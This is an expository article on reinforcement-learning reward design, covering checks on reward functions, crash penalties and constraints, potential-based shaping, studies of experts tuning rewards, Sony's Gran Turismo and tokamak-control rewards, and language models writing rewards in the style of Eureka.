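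These estimates rest on many assumptions. Knox and colleagues often had to guess the length of the route, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the gaps are so large that more accurate figures probably wouldn't close them. A fairer objection is that a reward can fail this test and still produce a careful driver. In every row of the table, finishing the trip earns more than crashing, so an agent that can finish safely has good reason to. The bad ranking matters when the agent can't drive safely, such as in fog or on ice, and should stay put.

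Knox and colleagues turned their review into eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

1. Does the reward encourage a way of behaving, without a good argument that this is harmless?
2. Does it ever rank two attempts differently from how people would?
3. Does its indifference point allow more risk than people would accept?
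4. Do trained agents show a bad habit that earns them extra reward?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Do two terms count the same outcome? A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car.
7. Did the designer tune it by watching how one algorithm performed?
8. Did the designer write down the reward, the discount factor, the step length and the rules for ending an attempt? Only one of the ten papers did so thoroughly.

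The second and third checks take only a few minutes with a calculator.

### Heavy penalties and cars that won't move

A practical argument for small crash penalties is that a large one may teach the agent to stop moving. This is the correct choice while the agent drives badly, but without practice it never improves.

The danger is real, and the indifference equation shows where it begins. With 10 points for a successful trip and 0 for staying parked, driving is worthwhile only if the crash penalty is below 10 times the number of successful trips per crash:

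| How often the car crashes | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 10 |
| 1 trip in 10 | 90 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 trip in 100,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed small penalty solves this, because the right size for learning depends on how well the car currently drives. They suggest choosing the true penalty by real-world standards, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it gradually to the true value as the car improves. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, so the agent skips the stage where parking is its best option.

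This is sensible, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and leave a demonstration to future work. Each increase in the penalty makes the agent's existing estimates of its future return wrong, so it has to relearn them. The last stages also have the same shortage of crashes as before, since the schedule does not make crashes more frequent.

### Constraints instead of penalties

Designers often know what limit they want and have no idea what penalty would produce it. *Constrained* reinforcement learning lets them state the limit directly:

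maximise E[G], subject to P(crash) ≤ d

Here G is the return from everything except crashes, and d is the highest crash probability the designer will accept. A common way to solve this is to subtract λ times the crash rate from the expected return and let the training algorithm adjust λ. The algorithm raises λ when the car crashes more often than d allows and lowers it when the crash rate is well below d, so the designer doesn't have to find the penalty by trial and error. Roy, Girgis and colleagues tried 343 combinations of penalty weights on their navigation task and found none that worked. They argue for specifying requirements as limits like this one.

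A limit is easier to discuss with a regulator or a customer than a weight is, because people who have never seen a reward function can understand "one crash per 100,000 trips". However, a limit gives the agent no reason to be safer than it requires, while a penalty rewards any further reduction in crashes. If the agent cannot meet the limit while driving, λ keeps rising until the agent stops driving. A limit also doesn't make rare events easier to measure. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, an engineer needs about 300,000 trips without a crash.

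For rules about single actions, a designer can also add a *shield*, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. A shield works for a rule like "never exceed 30 km/h in this street" but is much harder to use for "never cause a crash", because it would have to predict which actions lead to a crash.

### The bicycle that went in circles

The rewards described so far are based on outcomes. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, so an agent that has never reached the goal still gets some sign that it is getting closer.

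The best-known failure comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because on each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

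Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a small numerical example. A bicycle moves along a line of four positions. A step from the last position to the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward step between positions, raising it to 2, but leaves the reward for a step back at −1. One step forward and one back then return the bicycle to where it was with a net reward of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can always increase its return by going back and forth once more before it reaches the goal.

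Giving each bonus only once prevents this kind of repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models write, points out that a one-time bonus can still distort behaviour. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and gets a single bonus of 8 for visiting a checkpoint three steps off the best route. The detour adds six steps, so the robot gains 2 points by making it. Small bonuses at every step can be worse, because the agent may earn more by putting off finishing.

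### Guidance that cancels out

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for going backwards as much as it earns for going forwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher in states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets this extra reward:

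F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however badly the designer chose Φ. This is *potential-based shaping*.

The proof for a single attempt only takes some adding up. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With each step discounted as usual, the shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

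The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next part subtracts it again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. After T steps, the total is:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt ends in a state with potential 0, the first term disappears. If it never ends, γᵀ shrinks the first term to 0, provided the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping changes every policy's expected return by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as do the gaps between them. An agent that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it.

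Klassen fixes the reward in the bicycle example by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, a forward step now earns a reward of 2 and a backward step earns −4. Going forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as without guidance rewards.

With discounting, the cancellation is less obvious. Take the wheeled robot from earlier, with γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to minus its distance from the door in metres. It starts 5 metres away, rolls to 4 metres, and rolls back. The forward step earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04. The backward step earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95, or −0.9405 after discounting. The robot seems to have gained 0.0995 from the round trip.

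However, it still has to travel the 5 metres to the door. The shaping rewards for that journey were worth 5 at the start, but they are worth only 4.9005 when they come two steps later. Adding the 0.0995 from the loop brings the total back to 5, so the loop gained nothing, and it also delayed the reward for reaching the door. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual steps in a loop can earn a lot, and the theorem only rules out an overall gain.

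The theorem also solves the problem of the robot that, at γ = 0.9, did better to wait at a partition one metre from the door than to take the detour. Its designer can use minus the distance as a potential instead of as the reward, and add a reward for reaching the door. Waiting forever and taking the detour then both earn 1 point of shaping in total, but the detour is the better policy because only it also earns the reward at the door.

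Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added guidance is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to make such assumptions. For example, a single bonus for a checkpoint that every route passes through is unlikely to send the agent out of its way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

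The ideal potential for a state is the highest return the agent can expect from there. The best action then has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In a grid where a move went the intended way about 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of -1, they set the potential of each square to minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8.

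In 2003, Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's value estimates at the potential function Φ. Sutton and Barto's textbook lists initial value estimates as one of the right places for hints about how to reach the goal, so this form of shaping is consistent with their advice.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The cancellation requires a potential of 0 in every state that ends an attempt, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a designer gives the goal a potential of 0 and a pit just beside it a potential of −1, because the pit is so close to the goal. Attempts that end in the pit then keep a leftover shaping reward of about −1. The designer has unintentionally changed the task, even if a penalty for falling in seems useful. If the pit's potential were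 +1, the agent would get a bonus for falling in.

Time limits also leave a remainder from the shaping rewards. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that if every attempt stops after H steps, the remainder γᴴΦ(s_H) depends on the agent's final state, and so on its policy. With γ = 0.99, the remainder is about 4% of the final potential when the limit is 324 steps and 82% when it is 20 steps.

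Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only which policy is best, not how soon the agent will find it. At γ = 0.9, the robot at the partition gains 0.1 for every step it waits and loses 0.8 on its first step away, from 1 metre to 2. The detour is the better policy, but a robot that has never reached the door has only seen waiting score better than leaving.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. It could see only a small area around itself, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest route through the gap. They also tried a simple bonus for getting closer, with no charge for moving away, much like the one that sent the bicycle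 in circles. Each version had ten training runs of three million steps. With a view of seven squares by seven, the results were:

| Guidance | Success after training | Attempts ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-route potential | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for getting closer | 0% | 8% |

The simple bonus failed in all ten runs, and in ten more on a grid with a wall in place of the lava, with the agents going round in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares can earn up to 2 points in discounted bonuses, which is as good as reaching the goal.

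The unshaped agent's main difficulty was finding the gap, and the shortest-route potential helped by leading the agent there. The straight-line potential often pointed at the lava instead. Its lower success rate could be due to chance, since results varied widely between runs, but there was no sign that it helped.

The early deaths happen because any state that ends an attempt, including the lava, must have a potential of 0. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal therefore earned an immediate 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step forward. Dying and succeeding earn the same total shaping reward over a whole attempt, but only success also earns the task reward. The agent dies more often until it has enough experience to learn this. These deaths do no harm in a simulator, but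 they could rule the method out for training on a real robot.

On the grid with a wall, unshaped agents already learned reliably, so guidance could help only a little. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agent's view to five by five squares, all ten unshaped runs still learned the task, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-route potential never learned it. In these three runs, attempts that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, because the agent earned a small reward at every step for being far from the goal.

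Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to every potential doesn't change the best policy but does affect learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used such a shift to turn the small gain from waiting into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the gain from waiting can't be the whole explanation, and the two researchers don't identify the remaining cause. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one setting of the training algorithm, but they give a reason not to add guidance rewards out of habit, as experts often do.

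Another way to keep guidance from distorting the final policy is to remove it before training ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that gradually reduces the guidance to zero, which lets the designer use any kind of guidance. The agent still needs enough training afterwards to unlearn any bad habits it picked up, and the theorem does not specify how much.

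Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the driving papers used shaping, and they had studied eight of these in detail. None of the eight separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Only two acknowledged that they were using shaping, and one of these described the harm it did. A racing car rewarded for staying near the middle of the track kept to the middle when a better racing line lay elsewhere.

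Ease of tuning may be the best reason for a designer short of time to use potentials. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) compared them with ordinary guidance terms on a simulated humanoid robot. The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but the results depended much less on the weights. A likely reason, given the theorem, is that a bad weight on an ordinary guidance term can change which way of walking earns the most reward, while a bad weight on a potential can only make the best way harder to find.

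## How experts tune rewards by hand, and the errors they make

Anyone can use potentials and pencil-and-paper checks, but most designers still pick some numbers, train an agent and then adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues found this habit in 92% of the practitioners they surveyed. In experiments, they also found that a reward tuned with one training algorithm often works badly with another, and that people trained in the field regularly write rewards that describe the wrong task.

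### The Hungry Thirsty task

The experiments used a variant of the hunger-and-thirst world in which Singh and colleagues had searched for the best reward. As before, food and water are in different corners of a grid, a thirsty agent can't eat, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step and lasts until the agent drinks. An attempt lasts 200 steps. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back.

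A reward function for this task is four numbers, written [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The task metric is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. The reward has no term for the agent's position, which limits the hints a designer can give, but the designer can still reward the agent for quenching its thirst or penalise it for being hungry.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

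Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 of these rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the expected return of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger over all of training, which credited quick learning as well as a good final policy. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked all the rewards again.

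If some rewards were simply better than others, the rankings would be similar. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of pairs of rewards that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely, with a correction for ties. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

They also compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards. Three of the four (PPO, A2C and DDQN) use neural networks and took 3 to 11 minutes to train each agent, so testing the full set would have taken too long.

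| What differed | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at γ = 0.99, it has about a 53.5% chance of also beating it at γ = 0.8, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

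Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each score is an average over ten agents, and rewards that work about equally well will swap ranks by chance. In one of the most extreme cases, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank but was still ninefold, so a reward can be *overfitted*, meaning it works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used and badly with others. But the tau values may exaggerate how often this happens.

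Overfitting makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests another algorithm on the same reward, the second may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a training setting that the designer is free to tune. The results also suggest that a designer who changes the discount factor late in a project should expect to tune the reward again.

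### Thirty people with an hour each

For the human part of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people at four American universities who had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 people worked on a 6×6 grid and struggled, so the remaining 18 got a 4×4 grid.

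Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% of them added guidance to the reward. They could have used the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], unchanged, because every available algorithm could learn from it.

Booth and colleagues could calculate the best policy under any reward because the world was so small. They did this for each submission and checked whether that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were as far apart as possible. The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained three or four agents might never have seen a hard layout.

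Participants also overfitted their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

However, this test was rather strict. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, or only four steps per 200-step attempt. A typical participant had about three rejected rewards, each compared with the final one under three algorithms. That gave about nine chances for a rejected reward to reach this lead, and some could have done so by luck, so the 15 of 22 is best read as an upper estimate.

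### Scoring each state and forgetting the sum

Booth and colleagues analysed what participants said as they thought aloud while working. Most (83%) judged how good each of the four states was and gave better states higher numbers. Participant P25 ranked being fed and not thirsty best (1.0), followed by hungry but not thirsty (0.3), fed but thirsty (−0.35), and hungry and thirsty (−1.0), reasoning that it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger.

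As a ranking of states this is reasonable, but the agent maximises a sum. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the hardest layout on the small grid. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so on a typical trip the agent walks for nine steps and eats for one before it has to go back:

Walk to the food: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7

Eat once: 1.0

Walk back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1.0) = −9.0

The trip earns −5.3 over 19 steps. If the agent stayed at the water and kept drinking, it could earn up to 5.7 in the same time. Some trips allow a longer meal, and on others the agent gets thirsty before it arrives and turns back. On average, looking for food earns about 0 per step. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water and drink forever. The plain reward avoids this problem because standing at the water earns nothing.

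The same arithmetic explains why a reward can be valid in one layout and not in another. Participant P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives up to 0.5 per step for standing at the water. Looking for food yields roughly 0.66 per step when the food is three steps away, but only about 0.42 when it is nine steps away. P23 had warned that an agent would collect positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food, but still made the mistake. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything similar.

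Booth and colleagues consider this habit the main cause of the invalid rewards. Earlier research had found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback. It probably persists because the designer types in one number per state and never has to add them up. Participants also guessed some values. After reasoning about three of the four numbers, one participant said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

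The study covers one toy task, and its "experts" were mostly students: 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students, 7 undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher. Engineers who spend months on a robot would probably notice an agent that does nothing but drink. But the toy task had only four reward values to set, a known metric and a best policy that was easy to calculate. A robot's reward may have 15 terms and no known best policy to check against, so subtler versions of the same mistake could easily go unnoticed.

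Quicker feedback might help. In *LiveTune*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues (2024) let seven people change the four numbers during training while watching a map of where the agent spent its time. Their agents scored 86.5 on average, against 5.1 for agents trained by Booth's participants with the same algorithm. The comparison is uneven because it is between a few new volunteers and people from an earlier study. An agent trained this way is also hard to reproduce, because it depends on the whole sequence of rewards used in training.

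### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

A designer who tends to forget the sum could use a tool that does the adding up. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person who knows the task ranks some recorded attempts from best to worst. The program calculates the return of each attempt under the proposed reward, ranks them by return, and compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

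TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The designer can compute the score without training anything.

In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The person ranks these three outcomes and a gamble that ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time. Under the reward, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked, but the person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

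The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number. In tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided that the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states. This makes sense, as neither change to the rewards affects which behaviour is best.

A weakness of the coefficient is that it counts every pair equally. Twelve attempts make 66 pairs, so if the only disagreement were over that fatal gamble, the coefficient would still be 0.97. A designer should therefore check which pairs are ordered differently, as well as the coefficient.

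To test the tool, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants saw a ranking of 12 attempts, which the program had produced from the task metric to stand in for an expert's opinion. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they could also see the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. The average time fell from about 11 minutes to between 5½ and 6½, but the differences were not statistically significant. The times also exclude the work of ranking the attempts.

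This study shows that the coefficient predicted training results well in a toy world, and that people follow a helpful number when they have one. It doesn't show that they can write better rewards, because the participants only chose between two finished ones. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can by having another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers played the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. Everyone could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

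| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad after training | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight changes | 44 | 50 |

Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. One group of five had an average score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.20. This is only possible if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the result would have changed considerably.

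The group without the coefficient had all the returns, so they could have counted the agreeing pairs themselves. The benefit therefore probably came from having a single number to improve. The coefficient didn't save many attempts, and the researchers then looked for ways to fit the weights automatically.

More complicated tasks also seem to need more judgements. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Sony's researchers used the coefficient to predict which rewards would produce the preferred driver in their racing game. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons.

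### Finding the situation where a reward fails

A ranking can only reveal faults that show up in the attempts someone chose to rank. Many of the Hungry Thirsty rewards failed only when the food was far from the water, and a designer who never saw that layout had no reason to suspect anything. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program that looks for such situations. It treats the weights a designer has chosen as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes that designers usually choose weights that work well in the situations they have looked at:

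P(w | w\*) ∝ exp(β · R\*(w))

Here w is the designer's current set of weights, and w\* is the unknown set that would express their wishes in every situation. R\*(w) is how well the behaviour produced by w scores under w\* in the situations examined so far, and β is how reliable the designer is. The program uses this formula in reverse to infer plausible values of w\*. It then picks the new situation that should narrow them down most, and the designer revises the weights to handle it.

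He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The car's reward had six terms, for speed, steering effort, lane position, distance from cars, distance from obstacles and staying on the road. They asked 14 robotics experts to revise rewards over four rounds, using new scenes chosen by the program, taken from a list of the most crowded scenes, or picked at random. On a separate set of test scenes, the rewards revised with the program's help led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

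The crowded scenes were less useful than one might expect, probably because the experts had already dealt with the difficulties in them. In one example, the program picked a road with only two other cars, and the agent crashed. The program also found near misses that the experts disliked but that broke none of the scoring rules.

The method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. In He and Dragan's simulation, a planner could calculate the best route for any set of weights. With 100 plausible sets of weights and 100 candidate scenes, the program has to solve 10,000 planning problems per revision, and in reinforcement learning each one could require training a policy. The designer also needs a realistic collection of scenes to search. All 14 experts came from He and Dragan's own institution, and the simulated car was very simple.

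Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid running the environment. Two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of measurable quantities and a likely range for each. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, these might be the number of critical cases and the severity of the restrictions. A program then makes up pairs of attempts by drawing a total for each quantity from its range, and collects a judgment of which attempt is better. The attempts in a pair differ in at most two quantities, to make the choice easier. The program works out weights for the quantities from these judgments, and chooses each new pair so that the sets of weights that are still plausible give different rankings.

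An imagined attempt is described as a list of totals, so people judge it by its sums. This could help designers avoid P25's mistake, but nobody has tested that.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic, insulin and highway simulators, with two different goals for each. A language model read a realistic description of the goal and made the choices. The researchers used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the resulting reward with the true one. For the two insulin goals, the method's rewards scored 0.85 and 0.89, while rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same descriptions scored 0.27 and 0.79. On one of the highway goals, the method's reward did worse, scoring about 0 compared with 0.27 for the directly written reward.

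No human has made the choices so far. In a version that took them from the true reward instead, the program used 1,000 to 2,000 choices, which is a lot to ask of a doctor. Many of the imagined attempts may also be physically impossible, and people might find those hard to judge.

### How Sony's racing reward grew

Professional projects take much longer than an hour, and few teams publish their intermediate rewards. Sony's work on the Gran Turismo racing games is a partial exception because several papers describe its reward at different times.

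*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training an agent to drive a car alone on the track. Lap time is a very sparse reward, so the team rewarded the distance gained along the centre line at each step. With only this reward, the agent ground along the walls in sharp bends instead of braking. The team therefore added a penalty for touching a wall that depended on the car's kinetic energy.

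By July 2021, Sony's agent, GT Sophy, set faster lap times alone than four of the best human players, but racing against them was harder. That month, four copies of the agent lost to the four players by 86 points to 70, according to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion*. Peter Wurman, who led the project, said on the Gran Turismo website that the team had underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right without making the agent too aggressive or too timid.

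The penalty for collisions has to be calibrated, because an agent penalized too little pushes its way through and one penalized too much gives way to everyone. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) dates the agent's success against the best drivers to later in 2021. The team published the work as *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022).

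The reward for a later agent, in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), builds on that one and has eight terms:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Progress | Rewards distance gained along the track |
| Overtaking | Rewards getting past other cars |
| Shortcut | Penalises cutting corners |
| Barrier | Penalises using walls to change direction quickly |
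| Collision, by speed | Penalises hitting a car by the square of the speed difference |
| Collision, fixed | Penalises any contact with a car by a constant amount |
| Steering change | Penalises abrupt steering |
| Steering history | Penalises inconsistent steering over a short period |

Two of the terms penalize collisions, so the double-counting check that Knox and colleagues recommend would flag them. A plausible reason for having both is that a penalty based only on the square of the speed difference would be almost zero when the agent leans gently on a rival.

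The team kept making revisions after the agent was winning races. Polyphony Digital, which makes the games, wanted the agent to be a model of good driving, but the agent sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which was legal in the game but not always possible for a real racing driver. Wurman told Digital Trends that the team made changes to keep it between the lines, which left it very fast but "a little cleaner". A full training run for such an agent takes about ten days, so a team that waited for each result before trying another reward could test about 36 in a year.

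### Stricter rewards for a fusion reactor

The racing papers show which terms Sony added but not how much each revision helped. A 2023 project by Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center is a better source for such measurements. Its agent controlled a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. The agent set the voltages of 19 magnetic coil circuits 10,000 times a second. Training it in a simulator took days for simple tasks and weeks for harder ones.

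Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, started from a reward that an earlier team had published in 2022. That reward had a component for each property of the plasma being controlled, such as its current or shape. Each component used two thresholds to turn an error into a score between 0 and 1. For the plasma's shape, an error of 5 millimetres or less scored 1, an error of 5 centimetres scored 0.1, and the score quickly approached 0 for larger errors.

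The team combined the scores x₁, x₂ and so on with this formula, in which the w's are weights:

reward = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

With α = 0, this is an ordinary weighted average. A strongly negative α makes the reward close to the worst score, so the agent can't make up for a bad shape with an excellent current. For two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.5 at α = 0 and about 0.11 at α = −5. But with a strongly negative α, the agent has little reason to improve anything else while one component scores badly. In this example, raising the better score from 0.9 to 1 at α = −5 slightly lowers the reward.

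Tracey and colleagues tightened the thresholds to 0 and 2.5 centimetres to get more precise control. On a simple task, where the plasma only had to keep its starting shape, the average shape error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. They also tried tightening the threshold gradually during training, but the error was 0.49 centimetres, which was not a significant improvement. They suspect that the agent's estimates of future reward couldn't keep up with the changes. Knox and colleagues' untested proposal to raise a crash penalty gradually could have the same problem.

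The harder task was to create two X-points, places where the magnetic field shaping the plasma falls to zero, and bring them together. Here the team tightened the thresholds for the X-points' position:

| Training | Average error in X-point position |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 cm |
| Strict reward from the start | 1.20 cm |
| Original reward, then more training on it | 0.54 cm |
| Original reward, then strict reward | 0.29 cm |

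The strict reward that had worked well on the simple task was the worst choice here when the agent trained on it from the start. An agent that put the second X-point in the wrong place got almost no reward or indication of how to improve. After the agent had learned roughly what to do from the more forgiving reward, switching to the strict one reduced the error by 57%.

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results of training with the strict reward from the start varied widely. The agent with the smallest X-point error was also slightly worse at controlling the current and the shape than the one that kept training on the original reward, although these differences could be due to chance. The third row matters most for anyone tuning a reward by hand, because it shows that extra training on the old reward also reduced the error. Without that comparison, the team would have credited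 the new reward with the whole improvement.

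## Having language models write and revise rewards

Tracey and colleagues changed only a few thresholds when they revised their fusion-reactor reward, but even a revision that small requires someone to read the results of each training run, decide what to change and write the next version. Language models can now do this work, because a reward function is usually a short program and the models are good at writing programs.

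### One round of the search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a real round of such a search, on a task where a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model gets a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of the gripper and the button. The model then writes eight candidate reward functions in Python.

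The search program checks that each candidate runs, and all eight pass. It then trains a separate policy on each for a million steps and measures how often the policy presses the button. The policy trained on the best reward, A, succeeds 89% of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeds. The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same instructions, so a designer who asked for only one could have gotten either.

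The program keeps A and drops the other seven. It sends the model A's code, its score and a record of how each term changed during training. A had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. If the reaching term rose while the pressing term stayed near zero, the arm was probably hovering beside the button, and the model could respond by raising the reward for pressing. The next eight candidates are revisions of A. After a fixed number of rounds, often five, the program returns the best reward it has found.

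### Eureka and the expert rewards

This form of search comes from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier automated searches adjusted the numbers in a human-written template, but Eureka had the language model GPT-4 write the whole program. Each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, and the team ran five searches per task, so it trained 400 policies per task.

Eureka wrote rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 24 of them (83%), its rewards did at least as well as those already written by the researchers who built the tasks. The average improvement was 52%, after scores were rescaled to make different tasks comparable.

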